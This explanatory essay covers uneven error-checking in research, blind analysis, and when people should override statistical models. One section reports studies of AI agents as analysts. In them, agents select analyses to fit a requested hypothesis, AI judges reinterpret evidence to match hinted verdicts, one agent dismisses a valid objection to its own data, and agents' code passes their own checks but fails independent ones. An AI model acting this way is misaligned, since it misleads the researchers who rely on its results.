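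The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had shown they could run a regression. In the first state, 7.8% noticed the mistake when it gave the expected positive result, and 1.03 percentage points more noticed it when it gave the unexpected negative result. Ferman and Finamor had specified this comparison in advance, and the difference on its own is far from statistically significant.

The researchers later saw that the second state offered another measure. Someone alerted only by a negative result would notice the 99s in the second state if the negative result appeared there. The share of applicants who first noticed the error in the second state was 0.5% when the negative result came first and 1.46 points higher when it came second. Combining both measures gives a gap of 1.41 points, about 18% of the 7.8% base.

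| Comparison | Gap in detection (percentage points) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First state only, specified in advance | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| Second state only | 1.46 | 0.06 |
| Both combined | 1.41 | 0.05 |
| Both combined, including applicants who had not shown they could run a regression | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The evidence here that people check surprising results harder than expected ones is suggestive at best. The combined estimate has a 95% range from roughly zero to 2.8 points, and it depends on a comparison that Ferman and Finamor chose after the experiment. It is also valid only if seeing two conflicting results alerts the same number of people regardless of which comes first. The gap was 1.72 points in 2024 and 0.93 in 2025, and the 2025 figure could easily be due to chance. An experiment would need about 6,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gap of 1.41 points from the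 first state alone.

More than nine in ten applicants missed the error in the first state, whichever result they saw. Very few went back to the data dictionary even when they saw a negative effect after six positive trials. Perhaps some thought an invented dataset could show anything, and would have looked harder at a strange result in their own research. Even so, the experiment gives little support for the idea that surprise reliably makes people check. Applicants with higher coding scores found the error more often, but the estimated gap between those who saw the expected result and those who saw the surprising one was no smaller among them.

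Ferman and Finamor worry particularly about placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there should not be one. For example, a researcher might test whether a school programme "changed" scores from the year before it began. Researchers expect and want to find nothing, so a coding error that hides a real problem could easily go unnoticed.

### How much bias asymmetric checking creates

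A short calculation shows how uneven checking turns random mistakes into bias. Suppose a share m of analyses contain an error of size d, which is equally likely to push the estimate towards the expected answer or away from it. Analysts catch and correct errors that give unexpected results at a rate q_u, and errors that give expected results at a rate q_e.

Half the errors push towards expectation, and a share 1 − q_e of those survive. They move the average of all the analyses by +(m/2) × d × (1 − q_e). The surviving errors on the other side move it by −(m/2) × d × (1 − q_u). Adding the two gives:

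average shift towards expectation = m × d × (q_u − q_e) / 2

Ferman and Finamor cite a replication project that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies in leading economics and political science journals, so m could be 0.25. The error in their own experiment was about 0.15 standard deviations. With their gap of 0.0141, the bias is 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.0141 / 2, or about 0.0003 standard deviations. This is negligible in practice, at around 0.2% of the effect of about 0.126 that the applicants expected on average.

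If analysts catch 80% of errors that give unexpected results and 20% of the others, the shift becomes 0.011 standard deviations, or about 9% of the expected effect. Both estimates of the shift are probably too high for real research, because many coding errors change a result by much less than 0.15.

A bias of 9% may still look small beside the uncertainty of a single study, but collecting more studies does not reduce the bias. If each study has a standard error of 0.05, the average of 400 studies has a standard error of 0.0025. A shift of 0.011 is more than four times that, so a reader of all 400 would be very confident in a slightly wrong number.

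The formula also implies that a team that catches no errors has no bias of this kind, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But its individual results are worse, so an even error rate can't be the only goal.

### Errors found per hour

Defenders of checking surprising results harder can reply that time is limited and surprising results are where the errors are. They are right that an hour spent checking a surprising result finds more errors on average. Suppose 250 of 1,000 analyses contain an error of 0.15 standard deviations. Half of these errors push the result towards what was expected, so it looks normal. The other half push it away, so it looks surprising, as do the results of 25 sound analyses. Checking an analysis takes an hour and catches 80% of errors.

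If the team checks only the 150 surprising results, it fixes 100 errors in 150 hours. If it picks analyses at random, it needs about 500 hours to fix the same number. Both approaches leave 150 errors. After the random checks, about 75 of these push results towards what the team expected and about 75 push away from it, so they cancel in the average. After checks on the surprising results alone, 125 push towards what the team expected and only 25 push away, which shifts the average by 0.015 standard deviations.

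The better outcome depends on how people will use the results. Someone who needs one analysis to be right benefits from the quicker method, while those who average the results or train a model on them may prefer to spend the extra time.

The team can also check every surprising result and a random tenth of the 850 expected ones. In the extra 85 hours this takes, it should find about 10 errors. Since the sample covers a tenth of the expected results and a check catches 80% of errors, the team can estimate that about 125 of the expected results were wrong. It won't know which ones, but it can roughly estimate how far the average has moved.

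### Blind analysis

Physicists have another way to even out the checking, called blind analysis. The analyst settles and checks the method while the true result is hidden, so they can't know whether it is surprising.

A particle physicist who commented on *Error detection bias in research* described how he hid his thesis results from himself. He was measuring two numbers that, according to theory, should be below 1%. His program calculated each result, added a hidden random number, and printed only the total. If it printed 3%, he could not tell whether he had found something extraordinary or an ordinary value with a large number added. The program used the same hidden number every time, so he could still see whether a change to the code changed the answer.

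He finished testing for errors while the number was still hidden. When the code was final, he asked a review committee of other scientists on the experiment for permission to unblind. He then removed the lines that added the number. The true results agreed with expectations.

Jeng describes a case in which blinding changed the answer. William Fairbank's group measured the electric charge on small niobium spheres while searching for free quarks, which should carry one-third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. They obtained −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, very close to −1/3, zero and +1/3. Other groups could not find free quarks, and critics suggested that expectations had influenced Fairbank's complicated calculations. The group then added a random offset to the original data and redid the calculations without knowing what the offset was. This time they got +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted neither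 the quark model nor any other major theory.

The social scientist Robert MacCoun and the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter argue for using the method more widely. MacCoun told Nuzzo that people who get an unexpected number ask whether they made a mistake, but don't realise that they would probably have needed corrections even if the number had been what they expected. Perlmutter's team used a hidden shift in the mid-2000s when it re-estimated how much matter and dark energy the universe contains. Nobody on the team knew what the findings implied until everyone had agreed on the analysis. Researchers in other fields can hide a result by adding noise, moving participants between groups or concealing demographic categories.

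Perlmutter concedes that blinding is more work. One of his graduate students spent two years analysing supernovae without knowing her result. Blinding also can't be used for many decisions, since a doctor who must act on a model's output tonight has to see it.

Blinding also removes a useful warning. An absurd result often leads an analyst to a bug, but a hidden offset conceals the absurdity. If the World Bank applicants had not seen the sign of the effect, the few who noticed the 99s because of a negative result would presumably have missed them. Errors would then be equally common in both directions, but there would be more of them. A blind analysis therefore needs other checks, such as running the code on invented data with a known answer.

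Some errors also survive blinding because they don't depend on how the analyst reacts to the result. After unblinding, a good question from an examiner at his thesis defence led the particle physicist to a sign error in his code, though the error made little difference. Millikan could have hidden his answer from himself and still used the wrong viscosity. And blinding would have prevented the doctors in the pneumonia project from explaining the asthma rule, because they had to see it first.

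The sign error also shows why a ban on all changes after unblinding would be too strict. Nuzzo calls further fiddling at that stage obvious cheating, which is fair if someone adjusts the method until the answer improves. But a plain mistake still needs correcting, and the analyst can publish the results from before and after the correction so readers can judge the change.

### AI agents as analysts

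Researchers increasingly give this work to AI agents, programs that use language models to write and run analysis code on their own. An agent may still be biased towards an expected answer, even though it has no career at stake.

Some evidence comes from how language models test their own guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models that more strongly favoured tests that fitted their current guess over tests that did not tended to solve fewer tasks. Recent models with longer reasoning showed less of this bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) detected no confirmation bias in Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but measured an effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol. A finding about one agent may therefore be a poor guide to another.

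Expectations can also change an agent's conclusion even when its estimates barely change. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some were told to try different defensible analyses and select the results closest to that hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10% of its ordinary runs and 90% of its runs with this instruction, though its estimates hardly changed. Because the instruction explicitly asked for a particular answer, this result is weak evidence about what agents do unprompted. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which explicit prompts led agents to inflate their estimates, while milder framing produced only modest shifts.

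More investigation doesn't necessarily help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied AI judges that inspect files and other evidence to decide whether another agent has completed a task. The judges gathered the right evidence, but when the wording of the request hinted at a verdict, they reinterpreted the evidence to fit. They often changed their verdicts more when they investigated more. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that reported refuting a hypothesis with data it had generated itself, even though an earlier version of its test had reached 100% accuracy. The agent correctly raised the objection that its artificial data might be harder than real data, but then dismissed it with arguments that did not address it.

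Agents also stop checking too soon. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports cases where an agent's code passed its own checks and then failed an independent benchmark. The agent resembles an analyst who accepts a reassuring result, but these cases don't show that it would have searched harder after a surprising one.

Repeating the World Bank experiment with an agent would be a good direct test. Researchers could give it the same files, randomly vary whether leaving in the 99s produces a positive or a negative effect, and count how often it notices them. Running an agent thousands of times would be much easier than recruiting thousands of job applicants. Researchers can also blind agents in a way they can't blind people, because a fresh run need not remember the last one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses this by rerunning an agent on parts of a dataset to estimate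 how readily it selects an analysis when the result looks favourable. It then corrects the statistics for that tendency, and warns that an agent's own caution can't provide the same guarantee.

Even if an agent checks expected and surprising results equally hard, the people who review its work may not. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) interviewed 18 data visualisation practitioners about how they use language models. Eight said they look for visible errors, which one of them called a "sniff test", and five make spot checks. Only two said they read through the code. A sniff test catches errors that make a result look wrong, so an error that produces the expected chart is likely to pass.

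## The case for following the model, and the record of human overrides

An analyst who checks every result with equal care still decides which results to believe. Some psychologists and economists would greatly limit that discretion. They argue that people who overrule a statistical model usually make the decision worse, even when they are experts with plausible reasons.

### Meehl and the broken leg

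The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this argument famous in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would offend again. The experts did better in hardly any of them. Unlike a formula, an expert may reach different conclusions from the same facts on different days.

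Meehl did allow exceptions. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Ignoring it is right in this case, because you can tell without data that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

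People who can override a formula tend to do so too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reported that experts who could see a formula's answer and depart from it usually did worse than the formula alone, because most of their departures were mistakes.

Good exceptions to a rule are hard to find. Suppose a rule answers yes or no and is right in 80 cases out of 100. An override reverses the answer, so it helps only when the rule is wrong. Someone who overrides ten cases at random will spoil about eight right answers and correct about two, leaving about 74 right. To do better than the rule, that person must override cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. By Bayes' rule, the fact that prompts the override must be more than four times as common among the rule's errors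 as among its successes.

A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a nervous manner in an interview probably doesn't. The standard rises with the accuracy of the rule. If the rule is right 95% of the time, the fact has to be more than 19 times as common among its errors as among its correct predictions. These figures assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When one is much worse, such as sending home a patient who then dies, weaker evidence can justify an override in the safer direction.

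### Judges and a bail algorithm

To find out whether real overrides meet this standard, researchers need to know what would have happened if people had followed the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked this out for bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there decide which defendants to release before trial. The law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends).

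An algorithm gives each defendant points for things like earlier convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest, then recommends release or detention. The judges can ignore the recommendation for any reason. In data covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since lenient judges may see more misconduct just because they release more people. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants by risk the same way the algorithm does will match it exactly, however many people she releases. If the defendants she releases have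 a higher misconduct rate than those the algorithm would have released, she is worse at choosing whom to release.

Comparing the judges with the algorithm requires outcomes that nobody observed. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges kept in jail, and we can't know how those people would have behaved. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that every detained person would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

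The researchers filled the gap by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random. The judges therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more of them than others. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against that judge's release rate. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges released everyone below that score. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would release. Repeating this at other scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate for every release rate the judges used.

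At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they repeat these figures in the abstract of the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random.

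The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6 points, but the 69% estimate has one of 14, so the true share of judges who do worse than chance could plausibly be 45% or 95%. The estimates also imply that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate (14.7%) than the judges actually got (15.9%). If so, the people in jail were on average safer than the people the judges let out. But the 1.2-point gap between the two rates is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% figure.

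The comparison with the algorithm holds up better. The method depends on extending the line correctly, so the researchers also extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the least favourable assumption about the algorithm beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so the judges do not seem to have accepted more minor misconduct to prevent serious crimes.

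However, judges in this setting have little chance to learn a decisive fact that the model lacks. They usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes and almost never includes the prosecutor. A doctor who examines a patient learns much more that isn't in a model's data. The study also covers overrides of every kind, and nobody asked the judges whether the score had surprised them, so we can't read the 90% as a failure rate for rejecting surprising results.

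### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not measure each judge's performance precisely, so they divided the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts it used. Experience, race, gender and political party did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

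Since the two groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, the researchers looked at the information the algorithm leaves out. They built a model of each group's habits, which predicted from the algorithm's inputs alone whether those judges would release someone. Decisions made by either model would have led to slightly more misconduct than the algorithm's. The better judges outperformed the model of their habits, so the other information they used probably helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, and would have done better by sticking to their usual practice and ignoring whatever seemed special about a case.

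The written reports suggest that the weaker judges misjudged which facts matter. They were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though those warnings did predict misconduct.

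Weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while the better judges barely changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mostly on people the algorithm rated as low-risk, and misconduct among those released hardly fell. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. Presumably the judges saw defendants in general as more dangerous for a while, so low scores looked wrong to them.

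The better judges' advantage may come partly from the conditions they set for release. They were 9 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges set money bail more often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, that part of the advantage would be a good reason to copy the better judges, but it would not show that they can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

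The differences between judges persisted. If a judge's misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half of the data, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. A court could therefore use judges' past results, but not their CVs, to decide which of them should have more freedom to override the algorithm.

### Hiring, stock and sales forecasts

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the managers who overrode the test most ended up with worse hires. If they had overridden it because they noticed something important about applicants, their hires should have been better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, which is only one sign of a good employee.

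The medical evidence is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did. Doctors have a strong incentive to get their own treatment right, so some of those departures may reflect expertise.

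The best evidence about which overrides help comes from sales forecasting. In many companies, a program forecasts demand for each product and a planner then adjusts the number. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which suggests the planners were too optimistic.

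The difference between large and small adjustments makes sense if planners make large ones when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion or the loss of a major customer, and small ones when they only feel that the number is a little off. If this explanation is right, people who have no specific reason for a change should leave the forecast alone, even if a small adjustment seems cautious.

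People can also help when the model has too little data. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants could change the recommendations of a central planning system. Their changes reduced profit overall but raised it for growing products with a short sales history. The paper also cites a study on predicting how long operations will take, which suggests giving the person's adjustment to the algorithm as an extra input. The algorithm can then learn how much weight to give those adjustments, and it makes the final prediction.

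### When the score itself was wrong

The bail judges were overriding an algorithm that worked as intended, but on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave staff some scores that were plainly wrong. The staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. If it predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

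Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some scores with history missing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

Hotline workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This suggests the hotline workers' exceptions often reached families who needed help.

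The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct history, so a worker who read the file and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern. But the workers didn't ignore the scores altogether. Among cases that warranted the mandatory mark, they investigated 58% before they had the tool and 71% afterwards.

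The workers met the condition for Meehl's exception, because the file contained decisive facts that the tool had lost. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the paper raises the question of whether people who start with the tool would read the records as carefully. When scores were too high, the workers' adjustment was clear only at the top of the scale, and they still investigated more than half the families mistakenly marked for mandatory investigation.

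These results are compatible with the bail study because the two measure different things. The hotline study shows that people departed from the score more often when it was wrong. It doesn't show that they made better decisions than a correctly working score would have, and most of the judges in the bail study did not.

### A limit set in advance

A person can also restrict a model's output without replacing it case by case. Chen and colleagues analyse a petrol station whose pricing software might recommend $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station round the corner charges $4.80 and sets a cap of $5.00. The station follows the software whenever it recommends less than $5.00 and charges $5.00 whenever it recommends more. If X_a is the algorithm's output and X_h is the human limit, the final decision is:

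final decision = min(X_a, X_h)

A manager who steps in only when the algorithm's output falls outside the range that looks reasonable is a simple model of how people treat surprising outputs. Chen and colleagues first show that a fixed cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm gets closer to the best decision as its data grow, because with enough data the algorithm will be nearly right and the cap can only interfere.

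They then describe three situations in which a cap can help even when data are plentiful. The algorithm may lack information about the market, such as a competitor's prices. It may assume the wrong kind of relationship, for instance that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Or its data may contain reporting or measurement errors. The cap protects against bad data because a few wrong records don't change the manager's rough idea of a sensible price.

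However, the cap can overcorrect. Suppose the best price is $5.02, the software recommends $5.10 and the manager's cap is $4.90. The software's price is 8 cents too high, but the capped price is 12 cents too low. If losses grow with the square of the error, the cap helps only when the best price is below the midpoint between the cap and the software's price, which is $5.00 here.

An invented example shows how often data errors must occur to justify a cap. The best price is $4.90 on nine days out of ten and $5.30 on the tenth, when demand surges. The software recommends the best price except when a data error makes its recommendation $1.00 too high. The manager caps the price at $5.00. On an ordinary day with a data error, the cap reduces the pricing error from $1.00 to 10 cents. On every surge day, it makes the price 30 cents too low.

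Let c be the share of days with a data error. The average squared loss is c without the cap and 0.009c + 0.009 with it, where 0.009c comes from data errors on ordinary days and 0.009 from surge days. The cap is therefore worth having if c is above about 0.9%, or roughly one day in 110. If a data error adds only 30 cents, the loss without the cap is 0.09c, and c has to exceed 11%. A cap protects well against rare, absurd outputs, but when errors are modest it blocks too many correct recommendations for the few cents it saves.

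Setting the limit in advance also keeps the manager from inventing a reason to reject a price she dislikes, because she chooses $5.00 before seeing today's price. She can later check whether the station would have done better without the cap on the days it applied, though she will have to estimate how much it would have sold at the higher price.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, also wants people to use their judgement earlier. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight and concluded that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. But he doesn't recommend that governments simply follow their algorithms, many of which have had high error rates or been biased against women, minorities and poor people. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in public before they adopt it, and to give evidence that any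 human checks will work. His argument exposes a weakness in the case for following the model, since people who are bad at catching errors do harm when they override a good model but also can't be relied on to correct a bad one.

### Why people override

People override models for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. They may know a relevant fact that the model lacks, be averse to algorithms in general, or reject one particular output because it contradicts a belief.

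*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites experiments on algorithm aversion in which some people preferred human judgement even when the evidence clearly showed that the algorithm was more accurate. They also relied on an algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake. People were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output, even though they knew this made it less accurate.

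*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for algorithm aversion as mixed, since other studies have found "algorithm appreciation", a readiness to rely on algorithms.

Experiments can test separately whether people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm or because it clashes with their beliefs. Researchers can keep the advice the same and change only whether it comes from an algorithm or a person, or keep the source the same and change whether the advice fits what people already believe. Any difference in how often people follow the advice then comes from their response to whichever factor changed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, did both in the Netherlands.

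### Three experiments on selective adherence

Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate, but some read that the scores came from an algorithm and others read that they came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to trust.

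In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Participants usually rejected the score, apparently finding the written evaluations more persuasive. The tiny difference between the two sources gives no sign of algorithm aversion, or of the automation bias the researchers were looking for.

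The second study varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. For half the participants she had a typical Dutch surname, and for the rest she was called El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Many Dutch people hold negative stereotypes about this group, so a low score would fit what some participants already believed. The analysis covers 792 participants of Dutch descent.

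| Source of the score | Followed it, Dutch surname | Followed it, Moroccan-Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. They had planned a one-sided test because they predicted the direction of the difference. The combined difference has a p-value of 0.04 on that test and 0.08 on a two-sided test. Nearly all of it comes from the participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the surname made a difference of only one percentage point. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithmic advice is immune to selective adherence.

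The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Participants were less likely to follow a low score when the teacher had the Moroccan-Dutch surname, and also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm. The study ran in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

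The researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and the source of the score made no significant difference among participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms. But the people in this study also had different jobs from those in the second study, so we can't be sure the scandal explains the change. If it does, the scandal led the civil servants to believe that algorithms discriminate, and they rejected advice that seemed to confirm that belief.

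Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite a study of real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. This fits selective adherence, though the judges may have had other information about the defendants. None of this research measured what each person believed before seeing the advice. It relied on common stereotypes, which many participants may not have shared.

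### What people do when AI contradicts them

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports experiments that did record people's opinions first. In them, 377 Americans each saw up to 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They then saw an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. Accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus.

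People moved their answers most when they were confident and the AI disagreed. If they discarded advice that surprised them, we would expect them to have moved least in those cases. They barely moved when the AI agreed with a confident answer, partly because there was little room left on the scale.

The participants changed their estimates less when they started near 50% than when they started near 0% or 100%, whether or not they had received information about the AI's accuracy. Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, whatever the age of the person pictured. Someone who gives a 5% chance that the person is over 21, and then hears from the AI that they are, should move to 17%, a change of 12 points. Someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, a change of 30 points. The participants therefore gave up strong opinions too easily compared with weak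 ones.

Few people care much about a stranger's age, and participants may have known that their confident guesses were often wrong. They might defend a belief more firmly if it came from years of work. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) used a more personal subject, medical self-diagnosis, though with fictional patients. Its 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a scripted AI voice agree or disagree.

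Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI voice contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but people have little reason to change an answer after hearing that it is right. The confidence ratings are better evidence of bias, because confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely moved when it disagreed. Participants therefore took agreement as support more readily than disagreement as a warning. Nobody scored the diagnoses for correctness, so the study can't show whether participants who kept their first answer were wrong to do so. Most participants were acquaintances of the researchers.

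In a study of financial advice, people followed a model's recommendations partway. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from a GPT-4 model. About 81% changed their allocation. Of these, 95% moved towards the advice, and they made about half the suggested change. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios.

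Some participants wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect. They revised their portfolios as much as other participants did, but less of the change was towards the AI's advice. This resembles selective adherence, but the researchers asked about the belief only after the decision, so participants may have formed it to justify their choice. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and people who have since used much stronger models may give AI advice more weight.

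These experiments suggest that people often move towards advice that contradicts them, but seldom all the way. A bail judge can't move only partway, because she must either release the defendant or not. So a judge who gives the algorithm half the weight it deserves will make the same decision as one who ignores it, unless the case is close.

None of the field studies recorded what people expected before they saw the score, so we can't tell how many overrides came from surprise. A court could find out by asking judges to write down their own estimate of the risk before seeing the algorithm's, and to name any fact behind a later override. Researchers could then use the method from the bail study to compare overrides based on a fact the algorithm lacked with those based only on the judge's different estimate. If Meehl's argument is right, only the first group will do better than the algorithm.

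## How surprising results turned out when they were investigated

The studies of human overrides can't show how often a surprising output is an error, but surprising results that someone later traced to a cause offer some evidence. Two famous examples are the hole in the ozone layer, which was real, and a report of particles travelling faster than light, which was an error.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

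In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply. Most scientists had expected industrial chemicals to thin the ozone layer by about 1% per decade. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but NASA had published nothing about a loss this large.

The popular explanation is that NASA's software deleted the low ozone readings as errors, and that NASA's scientists found the readings only after the British paper prompted them to recheck the data. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole* notes that statistics teachers often use the story to warn students about discarding outliers.

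Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. They say the software flagged the low readings but kept them. The software calculated the amount of ozone from the satellite's measurements of ultraviolet light, using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles' totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where one unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it marked them as suspect.

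Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not see the October 1983 data until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours. The team first suspected the instrument, which had outlived its one-year design life, but quickly ruled that out. It then compared the satellite's readings with those from a South Pole ground station, which were normal and about twice as high.

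The ground readings were wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, reports that the South Pole group had read the wrong channels on its instrument, which it admitted in 1986. The next spring's readings from the Pole agreed with the satellite, and in December 1984 the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

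The conference summary supports Bhartia and McPeters, who have an obvious interest in showing that their team was not careless. The team submitted it five months before Farman published, and Gavin Schmidt added it to his article. The accounts differ on details. Schmidt says the software's cut-off was 180 units and processing started in August. Farman, in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, complained that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking, though he granted that "at least they didn't delete it".

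Because the readings had been kept, the team could process them again with new profiles for low ozone. After seeing the readings, the team was held up for a few months because it trusted the ground station, which had been reliable before. The station's normal readings led the team to doubt the satellite, when the team should have questioned the station.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low ozone values, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984. According to another of Schmidt's readers, people there told him to check his instrument's calibration.

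### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory 730 km away. Neutrinos are particles that pass easily through rock. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was a very poor explanation for the early arrival.

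Physicists had strong evidence against OPERA's result from the start. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth about three hours before its light, which the star's outer layers had delayed. If those neutrinos had been as fast as OPERA's seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years early. But they had much less energy than OPERA's, so physicists could not use this evidence alone to rule out that neutrinos with more energy travel faster.

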